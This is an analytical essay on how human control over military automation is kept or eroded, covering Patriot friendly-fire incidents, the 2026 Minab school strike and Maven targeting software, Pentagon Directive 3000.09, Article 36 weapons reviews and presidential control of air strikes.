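The Patriot, an American air defence system, can fire at incoming missiles automatically or wait for an operator's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile, and the jet's identification signal was probably not working. A British board of inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms, and they could not easily check with other units because some of their communications equipment had not arrived. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile.

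Commanders had tightened control between the two accidents. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, they kept launchers on standby so that a person had to ready them before they could fire. On 2 April, a headquarters ordered the launchers readied while the system was still in automatic mode, and the system fired. The safeguard relied on people understanding that this order could amount to permission to shoot.

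The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operations were largely automatic and that the Army trained crews to trust the software. That approach suited heavy missile attacks, but in the main phase of the 2003 Iraq war, Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights, even a very low rate of misidentification was likely to kill someone. The panel recommended closer human supervision.

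The accidents reduced the Patriot's automation, at least for a time, but did not end it. The first restrictions came within days, before any inquiry had finished. Commanders may have feared blame, but they also had good reason to stop killing their own side's pilots. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, later argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that effective supervision needs highly trained crews. Ordering that a person stay in control costs much less than training that person well, so a service under pressure may give the order without the training.

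People can also make mistakes by overriding a machine that is right. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Drawing on American operations, CNA (2018), a US research organisation, argues that international talks should focus on reducing mistaken attacks instead of on how much control a person has. That is sensible advice for saving lives, but where machines make fewer mistakes than people, it would weaken the case for keeping a human decision-maker.

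### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two US cruise missiles killed 157 people there, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. In March, Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) had put the death toll at 175 or more and reported that the US military attributed the strike to a "targeting error".

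Strong evidence indicates that an American missile hit the school, but the US government has not formally accepted responsibility. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) reports that President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us".

The role of AI is much less certain. US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, reportedly made heavy use of the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps identify targets. The claim that Maven contributed to this strike comes mainly from Bloomberg, whose unnamed sources took part in the Pentagon's review. As EconoTimes summarises their account, military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, Maven included it among the recommended targets, and some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed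 the site.

Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was not a finding of the inquiry.

Even if Bloomberg's sources are right, the original error was in the records, and a person compiling the list by hand could have repeated it. Automation may still have made the error harder to catch. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven before the war to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If Central Command made similar staff reductions, far fewer people had a chance to notice that the target was a school.

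The aftermath has also given officers little reason to fear blame. The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not published them by 23 October, so officers who might one day rely on Maven could not tell from the public record whether anyone would be punished for the mistake.

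Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This is evidence against the prediction that a deadly mistake makes commanders turn away from AI, but it doesn't necessarily mean that they delegated more. Software that flags a supposed barracks as a possible school gives a person another reason to stop, much as Ramos wanted.

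The danger is that checks multiply without anyone examining the target closely. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan worries that faster targeting will make human judgement "procedural rather than reflective". The Pentagon's findings could help show whether this happened in Iran, especially if they include how many of Maven's suggestions staff rejected and how long they spent on each.

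## What does Pentagon Directive 3000.09 hold back?

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its main rule on autonomous weapons, in November 2012 and replaced it with a revised version in January 2023. The directive requires three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before the armed forces develop them and again before they field them, a process called senior review. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. There is no public record of the officials refusing a weapon, though the prospect of a review may have influenced what the services proposed. Political leaders can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress.

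### What the directive covers

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies a weapon as autonomous if it can select and attack targets on its own, even if an operator can watch and override it. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the targets, but the weapon may do almost everything else, including finding candidates, tracking them, timing the shot and homing in.

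The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select a single tank or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not just a model of tank. A missile fired at one column of T-72s is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone programmed to attack any T-72 it finds in a valley is autonomous, even if both use the same recognition software.

Both kinds of weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and US officials told UN talks in 2018 that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. People may make this judgment well before the weapon fires. A commander might check that civilians have left the valley and limit the drone's search to one hour, and reviewers could accept that. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from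 the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy.

Four exemptions remove many weapons from senior review. The first covers all semi-autonomous weapons. The other three cover human-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases, human-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and non-lethal devices such as jammers. These three apply only to weapons used against equipment.

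| Weapon and use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a tank that an operator selected | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Drone that attacks any tank of a given model in an area | Yes | Autonomous, and no exemption applies |
| Supervised gun that protects a crewed ship from missiles | No | Defends people against fast or massed attacks |
| The same gun, used to select people as targets | Yes | The exemption covers only materiel |
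| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed vessel from drones | No | Defends an uncrewed vessel |
| Device that automatically jams drones' radios | No | Uses no lethal or physical force |

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was added in 2023. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had exempted only the defence of crewed vehicles and bases. The newer exemption will cover more weapons as the armed forces buy more drones.

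The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. Software such as Maven, which recommends targets to military staff, therefore probably falls outside it. If so, the directive's senior review could not have caught the error that led to the strike on the school in Minab, whatever part Maven played.

### A ship's gun and a hunting drone

Suppose the Navy wants to replace the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for an operator. The new gun would be autonomous because it picks its own targets. But it would be exempt from the three officials' approval because it would defend a crewed ship against attacks that may be too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one, and an operator could stop it. The Navy would record the reason for the exemption before formal development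 and again before fielding, and would still have to test the gun and have lawyers review it.

A new air defence system like the Patriot would probably be exempt on similar grounds if it protected a staffed base. Even crewed aircraft count as materiel. The directive thus exempts a type of weapon that killed three friendly airmen in 2003, because it classifies weapons by their intended use and not by how often they have gone wrong.

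Now suppose the Army wants a drone that can circle for two hours, look for mobile missile launchers and attack them without asking anyone. No exemption applies, so the drone would take a longer route:

1. The Army designs the drone and tests early versions. It does not need senior approval yet, because the first review comes just before formal development.
2. The Army sends a request to the under secretary for policy. That official, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. They check that the drone will break off or ask for instructions if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area. They also check how the design deals with risks to bystanders, how the Army will test it, and whether lawyers have completed a preliminary review.
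3. The Army develops the drone and tests it under realistic conditions, including enemy attempts to fool it.
4. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research under secretary's place on the panel. The Army must now show results, not plans. For instance, its engineers must have demonstrated that they can reprogram the drone quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.
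5. Approval covers the drone as reviewed. If the Army later wants it to hunt radar trucks in cities, the change of targets and surroundings could require both reviews again.

The Army could avoid both reviews by making an operator select each launcher before an attack. The drone would then be semi-autonomous, as long as the Army did not intend to use it in an autonomous mode. It could still search, recognise launchers and steer itself to the target. The directive gives designers a reason to leave the choice of target to a person, which limits automation even if no official rejects a weapon. The Air Force says a person will decide when its new combat drones use their weapons. If that person also selects the targets, these drones will not need senior review either.

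Much depends on what a service intends, because an exempt weapon may already have software that could choose targets. The directive forbids commanders from using such a weapon autonomously without approval, but in a long war the remaining obstacle might be little more than a software setting and an order not to change it.

### Waivers for urgent need

Any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require the department to publish it. A waiver would remove that review and its list of checks, but the directive would still require testing and a legal review by the service.

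A waiver could be justified if, for example, enemy drones were killing soldiers every night and a new weapon could stop them, because a long review might cause more deaths than it prevented. But rivalry also makes it easier to call a need urgent, so the waiver weakens this brake most when pressure from rivals is greatest.

### What has senior review stopped?

The Pentagon does not publish how many weapons have gone through senior review or what the reviewers decided. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. The defence act for fiscal 2025 requires annual reports to Congress until 2029 on the approval and deployment of such weapons, so some legislators may know more than the public.

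Even a complete list of decisions could be misleading. Suppose the services consider ten autonomous weapons. They drop three because a review would take too long, redesign five so that an operator selects the targets, and submit two, which the officials approve. The approval rate would be 100 per cent, although the directive had stopped or changed eight of the ten weapons. But the services might have dropped or redesigned the same eight because their software could not reliably tell a missile launcher from a lorry. The list would be the same in both cases, and only records of why programme managers made their choices could show which explanation was right.

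Proving that senior review has had little effect is therefore as hard as proving that it has held back many weapons. CSIS calls the process "incredibly rigorous", which would give a programme manager a good reason to avoid it. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Both assessments could be right, since a rigorous review can still allow weapons that its critics want to ban.

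### The colonel who misread the policy

The directive can also hold back work that it permits. CSIS describes an Army colonel who thought the policy forbade work that it exempts. An officer who makes this mistake may never propose the project, and senior officials then have no chance to correct it. The Pentagon may not notice this unintended effect, and one case does not show how common such mistakes are.

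The 2023 revision was partly meant to clarify the rule. According to Breaking Defense, the text grew from 15 pages to 24 but imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Officials added a flow chart to show which weapons need senior review. They also set up a working group of policy staff, lawyers, testers and AI specialists, which the services can ask whether a particular weapon needs that review. These additions probably made it easier to develop autonomous weapons.

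In July 2026 Just Security reported continuing disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. Misunderstanding can also speed up automation, because an officer who thinks that an override button makes a weapon semi-autonomous might skip a review that the directive requires.

Misunderstanding of the directive is a poor brake because the weapons it slows aren't necessarily the riskiest. It can delay a defensive gun that would protect a ship's crew while a riskier weapon goes ahead because its managers understand the rules better.

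### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI and national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review of the directive every year. It blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and told national security agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

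The memorandum also called for rigorous testing, for AI systems that people can monitor and correct, and for commanders to remain accountable. It did not order the Pentagon to abolish senior review. The Pentagon could comply by trimming the paperwork and keeping the three officials' approval, or by deciding that their approval was an unnecessary barrier.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who studied automation bias with Lauren Kahn, oversaw the directive's 2023 revision as a Pentagon official. He had said beforehand that its basic approach was sound. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, which he and Vinh Nguyen wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations four days after Trump signed the new memorandum, describes the memorandum as part of a wider effort to speed up AI development and undo Biden-era oversight requirements.

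Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to a hasty rewrite. In a letter to Defence Secretary Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians. Allies might then deny American forces the use of their bases or airspace, and an enemy who understood this could trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident. Gallego presented the reviews as a way to protect American military power, an argument that might persuade people who care little about regulating AI.

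Gallego also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire resulting from AI targeting recommendations. An answer could matter more than changes to the senior review, since the 2023 directive probably does not cover software that only recommends targets. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon organisation that works on autonomous weapons, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

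The Pentagon had not published an updated directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 version remains the latest public text. It may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without releasing it. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so the public might not see every change even if the Pentagon releases a new directive.

### Congress tries to write the review into law

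The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on 10 June, five days after Trump signed the memorandum. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the existing review process into law. The committee's Republican majority accepted the draft's provisions on autonomous weapons, which largely follow a bill that Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced on 8 June. The draft also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI.

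The draft would add requirements that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons and intervene in or end an attack, and that fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control. The weapons would also have to record the data and logic they used to select targets. Investigators could use these records to check whether the software or a person had caused a mistaken attack.

The Senate draft's requirement for intervention could restrict weapons more than the 2023 directive does. The directive requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off, but does not say that an operator must be able to stop every attack under way. Suppose an enemy jams the radio link to the Army's hunting drone. A strict reading of the Senate draft might require the drone to break off, because nobody could intervene, while a looser reading might require only a timer or a limit on its search area. The strict reading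 would rule out some of the situations where autonomous weapons are most useful, so the Pentagon would have a strong reason to prefer the looser one.

The draft would also create a repository of incidents, including system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. At present, a service can know about repeated problems with a weapon while legislators hear only about the accidents that become public. A repository would reduce the services' information advantage if legislators could read it and the services reported to it honestly.

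Other provisions would ban using autonomy or AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The committee also assigned the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request for that year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Congress can require tests, but they will be slow or superficial if the office has too few people to run them.

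The House text was less detailed. A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a section on updating the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the full House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. Both chambers' bills also became part of disputes that had nothing to do with autonomous weapons. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week before the House vote in protest at the war with Iran, and House Republicans planned to attach a disputed bill on voter identification to theirs.

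No final defence act had appeared by early December 2026. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the act by its Senate bill number, S. 4784. The Senate's provisions are therefore still proposals, and negotiators could remove or weaken any of them.

### How strong is a rule that its authors can rewrite?

Directive 3000.09 constrains the services more than it constrains the political leaders above them. An Army general who wants to field the hunting drone needs the approval of three officials outside the Army. A defence secretary who wants it could avoid that requirement if the deputy secretary granted a waiver, or if the department widened an exemption or replaced the directive. The secretary must notify Congress of changes to the directive but does not need its consent.

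Requiring three signatures also offers less protection than it seems to, because two of the three officials take part in both reviews and the under secretaries are political appointees who answer to the same defence secretary. If each official decided independently and approved nine proposals in ten at each review, about 73 per cent would pass the first review and 53 per cent would pass both. But when the secretary clearly wants a weapon, the officials may well all approve it. The reviews could still expose a technical fault, and an official with doubts could insist on more tests, but the reviews are much less likely to stop a weapon that works and has the secretary's support.

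The 2012 version of the directive lasted for more than ten years under three presidents, and Human Rights Watch found that the 2023 version did not radically change it. Leaders may have kept it because it rarely got in their way, so its long life does not show that it is strong. Its strength becomes clear only when a leader badly wants something that it would delay. NSPM-11 may provide that test, but the result cannot be judged yet because the update is either late or unpublished. If the Pentagon has not finished the rewrite, bureaucratic slowness has kept the old rules in place for at least three months longer than the president wanted.

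A law would be harder to remove than the directive, because the president could not repeal it alone. It would still leave officials considerable freedom, because the Senate draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the Pentagon would be the first to interpret the law's requirements. The strength of the law's limits would depend on who could grant waivers and whether Congress learned of those waivers in time to object.

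## Do legal reviews stop autonomous weapons?

In a weapons review, government lawyers check whether using a new weapon would break international law. More than 170 states belong to a treaty that requires such reviews, but observers have identified fewer than 20 that conduct them. Public examples of a review stopping a weapon of any kind are rare. Reviews probably do more to limit where and how armed forces use a weapon than to keep it out of service.

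### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that also sets out commanders' duties, requires legal reviews of new weapons. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" break any international law that binds that state. A state that buys a weapon abroad must make its own assessment rather than rely on the seller's.

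States may assign legal reviews to a standing committee or a single official, and they need not publish the results. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) points out that no international body checks these reviews and that there is no agreed standard for conducting them.

Russia, China and most European states are parties to the Protocol, but the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Turkey are not. The Pentagon has nevertheless required legal reviews since 1974, three years before Article 36 existed. Other treaties and customary law (unwritten rules that grow out of what states do and accept as binding) still forbid the United States to use certain weapons, and it is cheaper to find a weapon's legal problems before buying thousands of units.

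The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that this reasoning obliges every state to conduct reviews. The US government disagrees. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026), the government treats its reviews as policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Pentagon leaders could therefore cut back the reviews without breaking a treaty.

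U.S. review policy is also narrower than Article 36, covering weapons and weapon systems but not "means" of warfare. Buchan thinks these means include software that helps people choose targets, such as Israel's Lavender. If so, a party to the Protocol would have to review a program like Maven, but in the United States it might require neither senior review nor a weapons review.

### Reviewing a loitering munition

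A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then crashes into it. The Army's hypothetical launcher-hunting drone, which picks its own targets, is one. Reviewers would work through four steps:

1. **Specific prohibitions.** Treaties ban some weapons outright, including chemical weapons and lasers designed to blind. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, so the drone passes unless its warhead is illegal.
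2. **Unnecessary suffering.** The law forbids weapons that injure soldiers more than any military purpose requires. This depends on the warhead and hardly at all on the software. An ordinary explosive charge passes.
3. **Indiscriminate effects.** Users must be able to direct the weapon at a military target and limit its effects. This is the hard step, because the user of an autonomous weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, as the ICRC (2026) notes. Reviewers need evidence that the drone can tell launchers from civilian lorries.
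4. **Intended use.** Reviewers judge the weapon's normal or expected use and ignore possible misuse. They might approve the drone for one-hour searches of open desert and forbid its use near towns.

Buchan gives the example of an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately in rougher conditions. Reviewers could approve it and give commanders a checklist for deciding when to use it. Commanders would still have to decide whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive, since that depends on the military value of the particular target at the time.

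The fourth step lets a service make approval easier by describing a narrow use, getting the weapon approved for that, and asking to use it more broadly once it owns the weapon.

### Performance away from the test range

An accuracy figure from one place can mislead lawyers about another, even if the software works equally well in both. Suppose the drone recognises 95 per cent of launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of other large vehicles for launchers. In a desert area with 10 launchers and 20 other large vehicles, it would on average pick out 9.5 launchers and 0.2 other vehicles, so about 2 per cent of its choices would be wrong. Near a city with 10 launchers and 2,000 other large vehicles, it would on average pick out 9.5 launchers and 20 other vehicles, so about two-thirds of its choices would be wrong.

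The software may also perform worse in new places. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that performance often drops quickly when surroundings differ from the training data, even in ways a person would consider irrelevant. Engineers who repeatedly adjust a weapon to do well in its test area can make it less reliable elsewhere. Enemies can also cause mistakes, for example by altering a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military transport.

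Lawyers reviewing an autonomous weapon depend on engineers to explain how it works, and the engineers who know it best often work for the company trying to sell it. Foreign buyers may get even less information. In September 2026 Turkey, a major drone exporter, told a UN expert group that nothing in its report should be read as requiring anyone to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. A buyer could insist on access in the contract or run its own trials, but a small defence ministry may lack both the bargaining power and the engineers.

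Buchan would put the burden of proof on the technical experts. Unless they can show that a system is explainable, predictable and secure, reviewers may have to restrict it to defence or to stable surroundings, or insist on direct human control. If no restriction works, they may have to reject it. Developers often cannot explain why a neural network made a particular choice, so reviewers who followed this advice strictly would restrict a great many weapons, but nothing obliges them to be that strict.

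### When does changed software need a new review?

States and scholars disagree about how often lawyers should review a weapon again. Buchan thinks Article 36 requires a new review only after a material change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count, but letting defensive cyber software pursue attackers into their own networks would. Australia's 2024 guide goes further and extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including in service. British policy requires another review after any change in a system's use or capability.

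A rule based on material change could miss gradual deterioration. If each of 20 updates made the drone's false alarms 5 per cent more frequent, none would look important alone, but together they would raise the rate from 1 per cent to about 2.7 per cent. Reviewers could catch this by comparing every update with the version they first approved instead of the one before it. That would not help with a weapon that can change how it operates without an update. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a loitering munition may switch between attacks a person authorises and attacks the AI carries out by itself. The first review therefore needs to cover every mode the weapon can enter.

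Repeated reviews also delay updates that soldiers need. If engineers rewrite a drone's software every week to get round enemy jamming, a month's wait for lawyers would leave soldiers with a version the enemy had already beaten. Lawyers could instead approve a range of changes in advance and review the software again only when test results fell outside agreed limits.

States have come close to agreeing that they "should" review modifications that significantly affect how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. The UN expert group's draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), includes this provision. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign, objected that the draft listed reviews as additional to states' legal obligations, although Article 36 already requires them.

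By September, the paragraph on reviews included the word "must". Turkey accepted it only on the understanding that each state would follow its own existing obligations. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to another United Nations transcript.

A November conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the group works, could have started negotiations to make such rules binding, but it agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). For now, states have no new duty to repeat their reviews and no new ban to apply at the first step of a review.

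### How many states hold reviews?

The figure of fewer than 20 states comes from The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019), and Buchan still relied on it in 2026. Even if all of those states were parties to the Protocol, they would be less than 12 per cent of its members. A mid-2000s count found formal, full-time programmes in only nine of 166 member states.

Both counts may be too low, because a state can review weapons without telling anyone. But a single official also counts as much as a committee with its own engineers. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the procedures of nine countries, based on their answers to a questionnaire. Seven were European, and the others were New Zealand and the United States. It does not cover Russia or China, which are building autonomous weapons and are bound by Article 36.

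Neglect probably explains much of the gap. Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, writes of "poor implementation".

### Do reviews change weapons or excuse them?

Governments usually classify their reviews, so outsiders would rarely learn if one had rejected a weapon. In one of the better-known American reviews, US Army lawyers concluded in 1988 that using lasers against enemy soldiers was lawful, even if it blinded them. Seven years later, states agreed to ban lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser the same year, under pressure from campaigners and with the ban close to agreement. The Army lawyers had applied a vague rule about suffering, and it took a political decision to give later reviewers a specific prohibition.

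Article 36, the campaign group, calls national legal reviews an insufficient response to autonomous weapons, because states may interpret the law narrowly and reach different answers about the same technology. Reviewers assess only whether a weapon is legal, so finding a machine accurate enough doesn't address the objection that it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person. Legal approval can also speed up delegation to machines by shielding commanders from blame.

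Defenders of legal reviews think the reviews have most effect before anyone asks for final approval. Article 36 applies from the moment a state begins to study a weapon, when changing the design is still cheap. As with senior review, an engineer who expects lawyers to want a time limit and a fixed search area can build them in, and the review's influence will not be visible in the final approval. Some states even assess new weapons against laws they expect in future. Buchan attributes this to a wish to avoid paying for weapons that may soon be illegal, so these governments evidently expect the law to affect what they can buy.

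The argument about early influence is plausible but hard to test, because engineers would probably add many of the same limits anyway to stop drones from attacking their own army's lorries. Reviews seem to limit automation more often than they prevent it. Conditions such as "desert only" are also easy to ignore or relax, because they are usually applied through rules of engagement or operating procedures.

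### The lawyers who do the work

A reviewer who wants to reject a weapon, or attach conditions its backers dislike, needs some protection from those backers. In the United States, the judge advocates general, the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, oversee their services' reviews. Federal law bars Pentagon officials from interfering with their independent legal advice, but it does not stop a president from removing them.

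In February 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth moved to replace the top lawyers of all three services, saying that he did not want lawyers to act as "roadblocks". He did not cite weapons reviews as a reason, and no public evidence shows that reviewers have since approved a weapon they would earlier have refused. But the dismissals gave military lawyers reason to fear that unwelcome advice could end their careers. A cautious lawyer might approve a doubtful weapon with a few conditions instead of rejecting it, and nobody outside the Pentagon would notice.

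The administration has also moved military lawyers to other work. Ioanes (2026) reported in *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* that roughly 600 had served as immigration judges or special assistant US attorneys. Earlier that month, Novelly (2026) had written of dozens in *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs*, and reported that House Republicans had removed a proposed limit on such assignments from the defence bill. Novelly (2026) reported in *Congress wants answers on Pentagon’s use of military lawyers in civilian jobs* that a bipartisan provision would instead have GAO study how the assignments affect readiness and morale.

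Few military lawyers specialise in weapons, so the transfers may not have included any who do. The transfers could still weaken later reviews, because lawyers need years to learn enough about sensors and software to question an engineer's test results, and they will not learn this while working in immigration courts. Repeated reviews of autonomous weapons would require more of these specialists than the services need now.

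## Do better communications keep decisions in civilian hands?

Senior and legal reviews take place before a weapon enters service. Civilian leaders can also control individual attacks if they can reach the people carrying them out. A cheap, reliable link lets a president make decisions that once fell to a local officer because of distance, so technology can centralise human control instead of replacing it. However, American presidents have used this power very unevenly, and an enemy can remove it by jamming the link.

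### From the local officer to the president

A naval captain in 1800 might have waited months for a reply from the capital, so governments gave captains broad instructions and judged the results afterwards. The telegraph, radio and satellites shortened the wait. According to the foreword to a monograph by Lloyd Matthews, a retired US Army colonel, few people realized at first that circuits linking the Pentagon to distant commands could also connect the White House to those commands.

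Faster links do not give leaders more time to think. In 1966 American aircraft flew about 106,000 sorties (flights by a single aircraft) over North Vietnam, or about 290 a day. A president who spent five minutes on each would have needed more than 24 hours a day. Leaders therefore make a few decisions themselves and either control the rest through rules or leave them to officers.

Good communications also help civilians catch a general who stalls, which eases the principal-agent problem. But officers can also use them to keep civilians out of their decisions. According to Lamb's *The Micromanagement Myth and Mission Command* (2020), Admiral Joseph Metcalf, who commanded the 1983 invasion of Grenada, kept information flowing to Washington so that he could go on making the decisions.

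### Johnson's targets

President Lyndon Johnson once boasted, "They can't even bomb an outhouse without my approval," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Stennis Slams McNamara* (2012). He was talking about Rolling Thunder, the bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968. Records show he kept tight control of a small number of important targets.

In 1966 American aircraft struck only 22 of the 242 targets on the Joint Chiefs of Staff's list, according to the Senate Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee's *Air War Against North Vietnam* (1967). *Rolling Thunder and the Law of War* (Parks, 1982) reports that strikes on those 22 targets took up about 1,000 of the year's 106,000 sorties. Most of the other flights patrolled roads, railways and waterways, and attacked trucks and other targets the pilots found.

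Johnson therefore did not choose most of the targets American pilots bombed, but he limited where they could look for them. Targets within 30 miles of Hanoi or 10 miles of Haiphong needed specific White House approval, and a buffer zone ran along the Chinese border. Early in the campaign, civilians also controlled the details of strikes. Lieutenant General Joseph Moore recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rolling Thunder* that Washington told him how many aircraft to send, how many bombs to load and when to arrive. If bad weather made the aircraft late, he had to cancel the strike and start again.

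The White House at first approved targets a week at a time, and later a month at a time. The Joint Chiefs repeatedly asked to bomb Phuc Yen, North Vietnam's main base for military jets, but Johnson refused until October 1967, more than two years after the White House had put it off limits. In July 1967 he approved 16 new targets from a list of 129 and allowed attacks on no more than three fixed targets a day, according to the Joint Chiefs' official history.

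By late August Johnson had authorised 302 of the 359 targets that the Joint Chiefs recommended, or 84 per cent. He had approved some of them the day before the Senate subcommittee opened hearings on the restrictions. Most of the targets he had first refused were approved later. The subcommittee, which wanted heavier bombing, thought the delays had cost American lives by giving North Vietnam time to build up its air defences.

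Johnson kept the decisions because he feared a wider war. He didn't need an instant link to do this, since a courier could have carried a weekly list. Officers then made some of his limits stricter. The White House told them to avoid targets in populated areas, and commanders who feared the consequences of an incident turned this into a ban.

### Six minutes in 1975

On 12 May 1975 Cambodia's new Khmer Rouge government seized an American cargo ship, the *Mayaguez*. US aircraft tried to stop boats from taking the crew to the mainland. On the evening of 13 May, Washington time, President Gerald Ford agreed that the aircraft should destroy any boat they could not otherwise stop. A pilot following a boat towards the port of Kompong Som then reported seeing what looked like Caucasians huddled on the bow.

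The telephone transcripts in the White House's *Cambodia* (1975) show how quickly the pilot's question reached President Ford and was answered. A general at the Pentagon put it to Brent Scowcroft, Ford's deputy national security adviser, at 9:48 p.m. Scowcroft spoke to Ford at 9:50, and by 9:54 the Pentagon had been told to disable the boat without sinking it.

The pilot was not sure he could do that, so the National Security Council took up the question at a meeting that began at 10:40. General David Jones, acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said communications were good enough for Washington to make the decisions. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, complained, "Now we are debating with the pilot," according to the minutes, *NSC Meeting, 5/13/1975 (evening)* (1975). He thought it would have been better to announce that American forces would hit anything leaving the island where the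 ship was anchored. Ford let the boat go. *Abandon Ship* (Hughes, 2016) recounts that it was carrying the *Mayaguez*'s crew.

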